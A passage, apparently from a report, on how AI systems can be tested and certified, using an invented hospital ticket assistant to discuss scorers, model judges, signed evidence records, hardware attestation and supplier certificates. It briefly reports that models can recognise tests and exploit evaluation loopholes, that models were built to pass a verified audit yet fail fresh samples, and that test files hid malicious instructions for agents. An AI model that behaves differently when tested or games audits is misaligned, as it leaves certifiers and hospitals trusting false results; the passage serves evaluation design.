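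The assessor next has to find out whether repeated runs agree and, if not, why. The International Network distinguishes generating outputs from scoring them, which suggests a simple procedure. The assessor saves 1,000 replies and scores them five times. Any change in the verdicts must come from the scorer, because the text is identical. The assessor then has the same version of the assistant answer the same tickets again, and any additional variation comes from the assistant. A provider can fix an erratic scorer, but the hospital should know if the assistant itself is erratic.

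To measure how often the tool misses faults, the assessor needs systems with known faults. ACME could switch off the output filter, or instruct the model to quote tickets in full, and check that the altered system fails the test. It could also hide 100 leaks among 1,000 saved replies. If the scorer flags 85 of the leaks, it finds 85% of leaks of those kinds. The hidden leaks should include difficult ones, such as a phone number written out in words or a Polish address, and the clean replies should include order numbers that look like phone numbers. Both exercises are necessary because even a perfect scorer finds nothing if no ticket triggers the fault.

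MLCommons reports that members of its working group and researchers from the UL Research Institutes developed a "benchmark of benchmark reliability", an outside check that rates how reliably an organisation runs its benchmark. They are extending it from AILuminate to other tests. A hospital would still need to check whether the benchmark itself suits its ticket assistant.

Tools also change quickly. Inspect's release history lists 93 versions between the start of 2026 and 26 September, about one every three days. If ACME had used the latest version for its January certificate and again in June, it would have moved from 0.3.161 to 0.3.240. Most of those updates probably had no effect on a leak rate, but nobody can tell that from the version numbers.

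ACME could keep using the January version for the life of the certificate. This would keep results comparable but preserve any bugs. It could instead run the old and new versions side by side on the same saved replies and the same version of the assistant. If the two versions agree, the two series of results can be joined. If the new version finds leaks that the old one missed, the January pass is in doubt, and an assessor should rescore the January replies, which is possible only if ACME kept them. ETSI require each stored result to be traceable to its assessment cycle and specification, and that record should include the tool's version number.

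Sometimes the test itself has to be replaced. The methodology page for Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a set of model comparisons, lists 14 "legacy" evaluations alongside the nine in its current index. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a legacy test, and the index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0. If a certificate guaranteed a score on the older test, there would soon be no recent scores to compare it with.

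### Whether different laboratories agree

Laboratories in other fields check one another through inter-laboratory comparison. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, each measures it independently, and the spread of results shows how much they depend on the laboratory. For the assistant, the organiser would send every laboratory the same frozen version and the same set of tickets. If three laboratories reported leak rates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.1%, they could score each other's saved replies. If those scores agreed, the difference would have arisen before scoring, perhaps in how a laboratory set up the assistant.

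The spread in results between laboratories also limits which thresholds make sense. If competent laboratories typically differ by 0.3 percentage points on the same system, they cannot reliably tell a system that leaks in 0.4% of replies from one that leaks in 0.6%, and whether a system passes may depend on which laboratory tests it.

Government institutes have begun to work together on this. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described a first pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a foundation model as a proof of concept. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third joint exercise, which examined agents and aimed more to find problems in the method than to rank models.

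One part of that exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers took 79 tasks for each risk, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were requests to do harm. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident. For example, a user asked it to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contained a password. The agent's tools were simulated, so it sent no real emails and moved no real money. Two models acted as agents, two other models judged the full record of what each agent did, and people then judged the same records.

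The UK AI Security Institute reports that the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger agent and about 35% for the smaller. The best rates in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks reached about 99%, but the exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough. The scoring rules complicate it further, because in the tasks with accidental dangers an agent failed if it leaked the password, refused the task or couldn't work the tools. That suits a buyer who wants an agent that is both safe and useful. But some of the smaller model's failures may reflect a lack of skill, and a certificate about leaks would have to count those separately.

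Seah and colleagues use a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a model judge and a person give opposite verdicts. This is more informative than comparing pass rates. If a judge wrongly passes ten tasks out of 100 and wrongly fails ten others, its pass rate matches the human one even though it got 20 tasks wrong. The discrepancy rate leaves out tasks that people found impossible to assess. The human annotators could also see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the judges frequently disagreed with people and can't yet reliably replace them in assessing agents.

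In the fraud and leakage part, Singapore ran the main tests with Moonshot and the other participants analysed the results in their languages, so this was only partly an inter-laboratory comparison. In the cybersecurity part, three members ran the agent evaluations, according to the European Commission. A certification scheme would need a full comparison, in which every laboratory whose results can support a certificate runs the same test on the same system.

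### Scorers that are themselves AI models

Text matching can detect planted phone numbers, but it can't determine whether a reply is misleading or whether an agent behaved carelessly, so developers often have a language model grade the output. A model judge costs little and can grade many outputs without fatigue, but its errors can be much larger than the effect it is supposed to measure.

MLCommons publish error rates for the judge in AILuminate's Jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether attackers can talk a model out of its safety rules. In *What is the MLCommons AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5?*, they give a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If the rates mean that the judge passes 17.1% of harmful replies and flags 29.7% of harmless ones, it would produce these results:

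| Replies that are really harmful | Replies the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7% |
| 10% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 56.3% |

A system that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail three times in ten, and a real difference of ten percentage points between two systems would appear to be about five. A judge with this error rate could not confirm that a system's leak rate is below 0.5%, or that it meets the standard for AILuminate's own top grade. MLCommons says the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", and it planned a more accurate judge for version 1.0.

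False alarms distort the benchmark's main figure, the "resilience gap", less. This gap is the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. If the judge errs equally often in both conditions, subtraction removes the constant share of false alarms, but the measured gap is still only about half its true size. Equal error rates are also doubtful, because the attacks include role-play and encoded text, which may confuse the judge as well as the model.

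Agreement is better in some other settings. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used a model to judge 48,540 simulated conversations for behaviour that helps or harms users. In the cases that experts reviewed, the judge agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.667. These figures imply that chance alone would give about 50% agreement, and that the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. That may be enough to identify the broad areas a model handles badly, but it would be too little for a certificate that depends on a few failures in a thousand.

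The International Network recommends validating an automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample has to come from the intended use, since a scorer that does well on English chat may do badly elsewhere. In the joint exercise, one of the two automated scorers officially supported only English but had to assess tasks in nine languages. At least two people should also grade each reply separately. The Singapore and Korea institutes point out that human and automated verdicts can differ because of genuine differences of opinion about a task. If two experts agree on only 85% of replies, a scorer that agrees with one of them on 95% would be suspicious.

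Once an assessor knows a judge's error rates, they can apply the correction described in the previous section. For the Jailbreak judge, though, the formula divides by 0.532, which nearly doubles any sampling error in the measured rate. Narrowing the question is usually better. For example, an assessor can check whether a reply contains the planted phone number without using a judge. But the Network warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score and neglect what they care about. ACME could have an excellent test for phone numbers but no test for summaries that reveal a diagnosis.

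### AI agents that audit software

Some AI systems now look for faults in code. RepoAudit, for example, is an agent built on a language model that traces how data moves through a company's source code and reports likely bugs. If its reports can block a software change, it is a security control, and the company needs evidence that it still works, because a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the model's name, and RepoAudit's reports will still look normal.

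In September 2026, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues built software to keep track of this (*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*). It stores the company's policy separately from the evidence and attaches a fingerprint to each piece of evidence, identifying the model, prompt, code repository and other settings that produced it. Only evidence that matches the current settings counts. The software averages the results of each check and combines the averages into a weighted score, but failing a mandatory check fails the whole assessment regardless of the score. The verdict is pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the company's policy determines whether to hold the change or let it through as a recorded exception.

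To test the design, they ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, on a toy benchmark for a single type of bug in Python code. They then changed the policy, the evidence or the model and checked the new verdict. A stricter policy changed the verdict from a pass with exceptions to a fail on the same evidence. Changing the model made the verdict inconclusive, because the old evidence no longer applied. After a policy change, the slowest of three updates took 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 copies of the assessment with one worker process took at most 1.62 seconds in 30 repetitions, within the 5-second limit set beforehand.

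These times cover only the recalculation. They exclude running RepoAudit and waiting for the model, which are necessary to produce new evidence. The 1,000 assessments all used copies of the same evidence, and Lupo and colleagues did not measure how accurately RepoAudit finds bugs. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that software can withdraw an outdated verdict almost at once. ACME's assistant would have received an "inconclusive" verdict in March instead of keeping a certificate that still looked valid, provided ACME could see the change. If the supplier reported the same model name as before, the fingerprint might not change.

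An assessor would have to qualify RepoAudit the same way it would qualify a scorer, by planting bugs in code and counting how many the tool finds and how many false reports it makes. Without those counts, a clean report from an auditing agent may mean either that the code is sound or that the agent missed bugs.

### What providers gain and lose by sharing tools

Sharing tools saves time and money. The UK AI Security Institute spent two years building the software they use to test advanced AI, and released it in June 2026 so that others wouldn't have to start from scratch. A small laboratory can download Inspect and run a published test the same day. Sharing also makes results easier to compare, since the International Network insist that evaluators judge every system's outputs with the same criteria and scorer. It also lets more people look for mistakes. Generality Labs ask users who find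 a fault in one of their tests to upload the logs as evidence, which nobody outside ACME could do for a private test.

However, developers can prepare for a test they already know. They may train a model on the published questions, deliberately or because the questions were in the training data, and the score then rises without any improvement in ordinary use. Preparing for a narrow test can even make the product worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent studies in which training techniques aimed at one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently degraded others.

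MLCommons addresses this by splitting AILuminate's prompts. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test, and MLCommons (2026) plans to sell both kinds of testing to developers as a service. A certification scheme should ask for both scores, because a large gap between them would suggest that the provider had tuned its system to the public prompts. However, the provider can record the private prompts if the official test sends them to a system on the provider's own servers. Practising on the public prompts will also probably improve a system's score on the private ones, because they share a style, even if real users write quite differently.

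Replacing the test questions regularly deals with the recording problem. MLCommons plans to update the Jailbreak benchmark regularly with new attacks, and it keeps the existing attacks secret. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a change in score could come from the test rather than the AI system. The organisers can keep some private questions in both editions to help compare scores, and publish questions once they retire them. Outsiders could then examine the retired questions when knowing them no longer helps anyone cheat.

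Providers that share a tool also share its blind spots. In the tests described earlier, Microsoft's Presidio missed 22% of the personal data in messy text. If two scanners each missed 22% independently, both would miss the same item only about 5% of the time. If every provider uses Presidio, they all miss the same 22%, and the agreement between their results makes this harder to notice. Buying from different suppliers may not help much, since the four suppliers' detectors compared earlier all missed the same types of data. Similarly, a model that judges another from the same family may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Having people read a sample, or using a scorer that works on a different principle, gives some protection.

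A hospital that sees only a model's grade on a normal safety test won't know how safe the model is under attack. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate's normal safety test, but that all the models tested were less safe when attackers used adversarial prompts. In MLCommons's own draft results, 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack.

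Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news summary of the AI Safety Report, describes models that distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also reports that safety testing before release increasingly fails to predict behaviour in real use. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its contents. For example, a model could easily spot fictional tickets that each contain one neat phone number and all come from a customer called John Smith.

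More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. The International Network recommends that the format, style and difficulty of a test approximate real use, and ACME could rewrite old tickets with invented names in place of real ones. It could also mix planted tickets into live traffic, where the assistant has fewer clues that it is being tested. ACME can then compare test results with its weekly scan of production logs. If the assistant leaks in 0.1% of test replies and 1% of comparable live replies, after allowing for the scanner's errors, the test doesn't represent actual use and the certificate shouldn't rest on it. This holds whether the model recognised the test or the tickets were too easy. But ACME can make this comparison only after release, and so after the first real leaks. The comparison is also of little use for failures too rare to appear in a week of logs.

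### Whether testing is mature enough to certify anything

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, calls the assessment of AI systems "an open technical and policy challenge" in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The Center sees benefits in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest, but considers it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

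A sceptic can go further and argue that nobody should certify AI systems yet, and much of the evidence above supports this. One leading benchmark's developers consider their own judge unfit for important decisions, the institutes that ran the joint exercise don't trust model judges to replace people, and a system that earns a good grade in normal use can lose it when attacked. A certificate based on such tests could do harm, because a hospital might rely on it and be less careful.

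These results mostly count against broad claims. No existing test can support "this assistant is safe", but a laboratory can test a narrower claim, such as "in 2,000 English retail tickets, version 1.4 repeated planted phone numbers and email addresses at a rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence". People agree on what counts as a failure, most of the scoring is text matching, and an assessor can plant leaks to measure how many the scorer misses. Another laboratory can repeat the whole procedure. The claim covers very little, but a buyer could use this kind of test to find out whether the March model made leaks worse.

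This reply is convincing for properties that people can define and plant in advance. It is much weaker for an agent that reads files, sends messages and spends money, because such an agent can fail in an enormous number of ways and the scoring depends on judges whose scores often differ from people's. Certification could reasonably begin with claims about plantable properties and leave claims about agents to written reports, where experts can explain their doubts more fully than a pass or fail result allows.

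MLCommons also plans a "risk label" that condenses benchmark results into a clear indicator for non-specialist decision-makers. A busy hospital manager would welcome this more readily than a set of narrow claims, and it would fill a gap, since ISO/IEC 42001 specifies procedures but no measured limits on risk. But the label would have to leave out most of the conditions under which the underlying claim holds, including the language, the type of use and the judge's error rate. A manager who reads "low risk" on a label for a general-purpose chat model may think it covers an untested assistant that handles patients' messages in Polish.

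## Recording evidence that others can check and reuse

The hospital and the certification body both rely on tests they didn't run. To check a result, or reuse it after a change, they need a record of what ACME tested, how and when.

### What an evidence record contains

ETSI's sample report on the ticket assistant gives the result and names an evidence file, but a reader couldn't repeat the test, because the report omits the scanner's version, the assistant's settings and the number of outputs scanned. A fuller record, here for a test with planted phone numbers, might look like this (all entries are invented):

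| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 142, following no. 141 |
| System | Assistant v1.4, supplier's model of 10 January, instruction set 27, output filter 3 |
| Configuration | English, drafts only, no external tools; settings file with hash 9f2c… |
| Tool | Inspect 0.3.161, ticket set 5, exact-match scorer 2 |
| Time and reason | 12 January 2026, 09:00 to 11:40 UTC; weekly run |
| Result | 4 leaks in 2,000 replies (0.2%, upper bound 0.46%); threshold 0.5%; pass |
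| Raw data | All 2,000 tickets and replies, in archive file 142 with hash 41d7… |
| Retention | Raw data and record until one year after the certificate ends |
| Signature | ACME quality team; public log entry 88120 |

The version numbers and the raw replies let a second assessor rescore the same test later. The consecutive record numbers make it harder to drop a failed run, because a missing number would be visible.

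*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which concerns hardware benchmarks, proposes that every published number carry a fingerprint of the record that produced it, so a reader can trace the number back to the measurement. It also cites studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without raising an error. An assessor who has the raw data can check for such errors by repeating the calculation on another machine.

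ETSI requires the provider to specify how long it keeps evidence, but sets no minimum. ACME keeps evidence for 180 days, which is too short for a certificate that lasts a year. It would delete the replies of 12 January in July, so nobody could rescore them if a patient complained in August. Keeping evidence from production logs for longer creates a privacy risk, because the file contains the personal data that leaked. ACME could delete the text and keep only the record, but this would also prevent rescoring. Tests on fictional tickets avoid this problem because the tickets contain no real personal data.

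ACME should also keep its own copy of the evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A record that only linked to results on that platform would lose its evidence.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. If someone changed a single digit in the 2,000 saved replies, the hash would be completely different. Anyone who later receives the replies can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record.

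A digital signature ties the record to whoever made it. ACME creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It signs the record's hash with the private key, and the hospital checks the signature with the public one. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, also hashes the content and signs the hash.

Even with the signature, ACME could change four leaks to two in June, backdate the file and sign it again. A transparency log makes this detectable. It is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If ACME enters the record's hash in the log on 12 January, a version rewritten in June won't match it. The entry reveals the hash but not the record's contents. Sigstore has such a log, called Rekor, and issues temporary keys linked to the signer's online identity, according to *Human-Certified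 Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

ACME could run ten tests and log only the best result, and the log would not show the other nine. A scheme could require providers to log every planned run before it starts, which would make a missing result visible. ACME could still practise in private beforehand unless the assessor controls access to the test.

All of this shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test was sound. If ACME's scorer missed every leak, the record would show zero leaks and still have a valid signature. Stronger cryptography has the same limit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that could pass a cryptographically verified audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh samples. Auditors therefore need test data that the provider hasn't seen.

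### Signed models and lists of components

The same techniques can identify a model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually consists of several files, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and settings. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list once. A successful check confirms that the expected publisher released the model and that nobody has changed it since.

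Signed models are already in use. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that automatically signs each model at upload and records each signing in a public log. However, OpenSSF points out that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face do not show whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. If somebody tampers with a model before upload, it will still receive a valid signature.

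ACME cannot hash its model at all, because it rents the model through the supplier's interface and never receives the files. It can record only the model name and date that the supplier reports.

ACME can keep an inventory of the assistant's other parts. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and documentation such as known limitations. SLSA is a framework for recording how a program was built, including the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. If a component turns out to be faulty, ACME can search these records to find the affected products.

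Many inventories contain little information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. Every bill had a name and version, but only 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% covered safety risks. Almost all had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) contained meaningful text rather than a placeholder.

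The tool may have caused some of the gaps, because the field for intended use was empty in every list even though publishers often describe intended use in a model's documentation. Whatever the cause, an assessor who only checks that a field has an entry will overestimate what the inventory contains. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews research that still lists a model's origin, integrity and dependencies among the main unresolved problems in the supply chain for language models.

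### Proof that a test ran on a given model

ACME could sign a record that names the January model but run the test on a different one. Secure hardware can rule this out with a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with its own secret key. This signed measurement is called an attestation.

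In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs AI tests in a sealed environment. The provider and the auditor first check that the environment is genuine. The provider then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. The environment runs the test and produces an attestation that links hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. This attestation goes into a public log. The process hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the provider.

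In the design's last step, the provider loads the model into a sealed environment for use, and the process stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. Each reply then comes with an attestation, so a customer can check that it came from the tested model. The hospital had no such link between the tested model and the deployed one in March.

The assistant is more than a model, so the measurement would have to cover its other parts too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) outlines a design that also hashes the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the software. An outside verifier compares the hashes with a signed public list of approved versions. ACME could publish hashes of instruction set 27 and output filter 3 in the same way. The hospital would then notice if the instructions changed, even though it couldn't read them.

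The verifier also has to send a new random number for the chip to include in each attestation, or else ACME could present January's attestation again in June. This step is easy to get wrong, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a flaw in reference software for checking attestations. The paper also cautions that signed packages of evidence about an AI agent's actions don't by themselves prove that the contents are true or that the agent complied with the law.

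An outsider usually can't confirm a result by running the model again, either. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which simulated linking an agent's outcome to an attested machine, explains that a third party can't rerun the model on the recorded input and expect the same output. The attestation shows that an outcome is tied to a particular state of the machine, but the model might have produced a different outcome. An assessor who doubts the four leaks in ACME's record can rescore the saved replies, or test a fresh sample and check whether the two leak rates are statistically compatible.

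### What hardware-backed proof costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model, on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on similar processors without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). If ACME's 2,000 tickets and replies came to a million tokens, the sealed test would cost only $58 but take more than six days at the measured 1.84 tokens a second. ACME could barely run it every week and could not use it for a check just before a deployment. The GPU would finish in under an hour and a half.

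GPUs with a secure mode are much faster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both tested NVIDIA's H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, needs no secure hardware. It shows mathematically that a particular secret model produced a reply, and *zkComposer* (2026) measures the overhead of doing this.

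| Method | Measured by | Cost relative to ordinary operation |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment, ordinary processors | Schnabl and colleagues | 2.2 times the price |
| Secure mode, H100 GPU | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 4–8% less output per second |
| Secure mode, H100 GPU | Wang and colleagues | 15% and 17.5% less, for two models |
| Secure mode, B200 GPU | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% less if well configured, 30–40% less with standard software |
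| Zero-knowledge proof | *zkComposer* | 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, against 0.095 seconds to generate the reply |

The two H100 figures come from different models and workloads, so neither applies generally. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and didn't measure start-up or attestation time. Still, even a 17.5% loss is acceptable for a test that runs once a week. The zero-knowledge proof took more than 1,500 times as long as the reply, which is too slow for routine tests of large models.

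Cost is no longer the main obstacle to using secure GPUs. In September 2026, Ansari reviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that customers can rent secure hardware, but none of the four companies offers it through its model API. Three have offered tools that produce evaluation reports, but none of the three signs the results. Ansari considers zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for individual replies to be still in research, perhaps five to ten years from use.

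ACME therefore can't get hardware-backed proof for a model it rents in the usual way from these companies. It could run an open model on secure hardware itself. Otherwise it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes, and a fixed set of prompts that ACME runs daily to check whether the replies change.

Secure hardware also requires everyone to shift their trust to its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But this would put the model and the test questions in several environments, and a breach of any one could leak them.

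### What the assessor, the regulator and the public can see

Evidence can contain trade secrets, private test questions, personal data and descriptions of weaknesses that the provider hasn't fixed. ETSI deals with this through documentation profiles, which give each kind of reader a different part of the file.

| Reader | Documents in the profile |
|---|---|
| Provider | Everything, including design decisions and version history |
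| Assessment body | Links from requirements to tests, test protocols, results and audit logs |
| Regulator | Conformity status, deviations in risk and links to legal requirements |
| Company that operates the system | Monitoring dashboards and alerts |
| Users and people affected | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety |

A regulator investigating a leak would need more than this, because its profile doesn't include the test protocols or the raw results.

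Providers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of the scanner would show an attacker which kinds of data it misses, and published test tickets would soon be useless as a test. These reasons don't apply to the scope, the sample size, the threshold, the rule for deciding a pass or the date, which ACME could publish without revealing an instruction or a ticket.

A public log helps with the documents that remain confidential. If ACME logs the hash of its full evidence file in January and gives the file to its assessor, a regulator who asks for the file in August can check that it received the same one. This prevents ACME from showing a flattering version to one and an accurate version to the other. If a file's contents are short and predictable, an outsider can use the hash to guess them. For example, someone who suspects that a file contains only a phone number can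 hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing prevents this.

### Using a supplier's evidence

Much of the evidence about the assistant belongs to other companies. Under ETSI's nested operationalization, ACME's software could, for example, query the model's conformity status every week. That status may depend on a query to a company that supplied training data, and so on along what ETSI calls a "chain of assurance".

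Along with the status, the supplier's response has to state which version and uses the status covers, when the supplier last ran the tests and who signed the result. Otherwise, the supplier could return a valid status for a model that ACME no longer uses. None of the three statuses ETSI lists (compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant) fits a supplier whose system doesn't respond, so the safest choice is to record the status as unknown. If ACME's software kept the last good response instead, a supplier could hide a failure by going offline.

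HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, lets a company that builds on a certified supplier "inherit" the assessment results for controls that the supplier operates. The company's own assessor then doesn't examine those controls again. HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* sorts 44 security requirements for AI by how far their results can be inherited.

| Inheritance | Requirements | Example |
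|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | Restricting access to the AI model |
| Partial | 21 | Logging inputs and outputs, which both companies do in their own part of the system |
| None | 19 | Designing the application so that people can intervene |

The supplier must take part in the programme and have had the relevant requirements assessed in a form that others can inherit. One assessment of a model supplier with hundreds of customers could then replace much repeated work. HITRUST stresses that 57% of the requirements are at least partly inheritable. But only 9% are fully inheritable, and ACME must still do some of the work for the rest. All 44 are security requirements, so even complete inheritance wouldn't provide evidence that the assistant's replies are correct.

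### How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Suppose the hospital switches on three more functions, each with its own certificate. A search tool finds similar past tickets, and its tests show that it displays them only to authorised staff. A language model summarises whatever text it receives, and its tests show that the summaries are accurate. An email tool sends a reply only to the address on the ticket. ACME's output filter, which has also been tested, removes phone numbers and email addresses.

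A patient writes to a hospital to ask whether anyone else has had a rash from a certain drug. The hospital's AI assistant has a staff member's permissions, so its search tool returns another patient's ticket. The model accurately summarises the ticket, including the name and diagnosis. The filter finds no phone number or email address, and the email tool sends the reply to the patient who asked. The hospital has disclosed a patient's medical history even though every part of the system met its requirements.

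The assistant broke the rule that one patient's information must not reach another, and no certificate covered that rule. The rule applies to the whole path from the search to the email, so only a test of the complete assistant can check it. An assessor could plant a fictional patient with an unusual name in the old tickets, send questions from other addresses and see whether the name appears in a reply. A better filter might catch this leak, but the assessor would still need to test the filter in place, with the hospital's permissions and data.

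Small failure rates can also add up. Suppose five components each leak personal data in 0.2% of replies, below ACME's threshold of 0.5%. If the leaks are independent and no later component removes them, the share of replies with at least one leak is 1 − 0.998^5, or about 1%, so the assistant would fail even though each component passes. The true figure could be lower if the same difficult tickets cause several of the leaks or if the filter catches some, and higher if interactions between components cause more leaks.

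Component evidence can still help the assessor find where a leak began, and it spares ACME from repeating tests that a supplier has done well. If the model's tests already cover attempts to extract its training data, ACME can concentrate on testing search, permissions and email.

### How often a supplier changes something

ACME would have to repeat its system-level tests often. Suppose the assistant depends on five suppliers, and each has a 10% chance in any month of making a change large enough to put earlier evidence in doubt. If the changes are independent, the chance that none of the suppliers makes one is 0.9^5, or 59%. At least one supplier would therefore make such a change in 41% of months, or about five months a year.

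| Suppliers | Months with at least one material change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The 10% figure and the independence of the suppliers are both assumptions. If all five suppliers always changed together, perhaps because they build on the same model, at least one would change in 10% of months, with a great deal to retest each time. If no two ever changed in the same month, it would be 50% of months. If they change independently, an annual certificate has about a 0.2% chance (0.9^60) of reaching its end without any such change.

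### When a supplier loses its certificate

Suppose assessors find that a supplier's model repeats personal data from its training and withdraw its certificate. News of the withdrawal has to reach ACME, every other company that uses the model, and their customers, some of whom may never have heard of the supplier.

If each company only queries the one directly above it, news of a withdrawn certificate spreads slowly. Suppose a training data supplier loses its certificate. The model supplier queries it weekly, ACME queries the model supplier weekly and the hospital queries ACME weekly. Even if every company updated its own status immediately, the hospital could wait three weeks to find out, and would wait about ten days on average. If they all read the same public list of withdrawals every week instead, none would wait longer than a week. But to use the list, the hospital has to know which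 components its assistant contains, and ETSI's profile for operators doesn't include an inventory of them.

Web browsers have faced a similar problem for decades. A website's certificate confirms its identity, and the issuer can revoke it, for example after someone steals the site's private key. Browsers could download lists of revoked certificates, but the lists grew long. They could instead check each certificate with the issuer, but this was slow and revealed to the issuer which sites people visited. When the issuer didn't respond, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise an outage at the issuer would have blocked access to every site using its certificates. An attacker who could block the check could therefore keep using a revoked certificate.

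Certificates that expire sooner reduce the need for revocation. In 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. AI certification schemes could do the same with a supplier's status. If each status expired after a week unless the certification body renewed it, a withdrawal would take effect within a week even if no revocation message arrived. But a failure at the certification body could cause thousands of systems with no faults to lose their status at once. A hospital can't close its support desk for that reason, so a scheme needs a fallback, such as a few days' grace in which staff check every draft.

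In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Google later developed public logs of website certificates, and its Chrome browser now rejects new certificates that don't appear in them. Site owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. A similar log for AI certificates, covering suspensions and withdrawals as well as new certificates, would stop ACME from hiding from the hospital that a supplier's certificate had been withdrawn. But a log only helps if somebody reads it, so ACME's software would have to compare new entries with its inventory and alert the customers affected.

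A browser can simply reject a revoked web certificate, but AI certification needs a different response because a fault in the supplier's model doesn't necessarily make ACME's assistant unsafe. ACME's filter may remove the data, or its customers may not use the affected function. If thousands of products use the model, automatically withdrawing all their certificates would penalise many sound products, while leaving the certificates unchanged would mislead buyers. A scheme could instead mark every dependent certificate "under review" at once and set a deadline for new system-level tests. The withdrawal notice should name the affected versions and give the reason, because a data leak calls for quite different tests from a supplier's failure to renew on time.

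## Deciding who assesses and who issues the certificate

If a weekly scan finds too many phone numbers in the assistant's replies, someone has to decide whether ACME keeps its certificate. Under CABCA, ACME may judge the evidence itself, give it to an outside assessor or submit it to an accredited certification body. The measurements can be identical in all three cases. For the hospital, the difference is who judged them and who is responsible for the judgement.

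### Self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification

| Path | Who judges the evidence | What the hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | ACME | ACME's own statement that the assistant conforms |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually an audit opinion or report |
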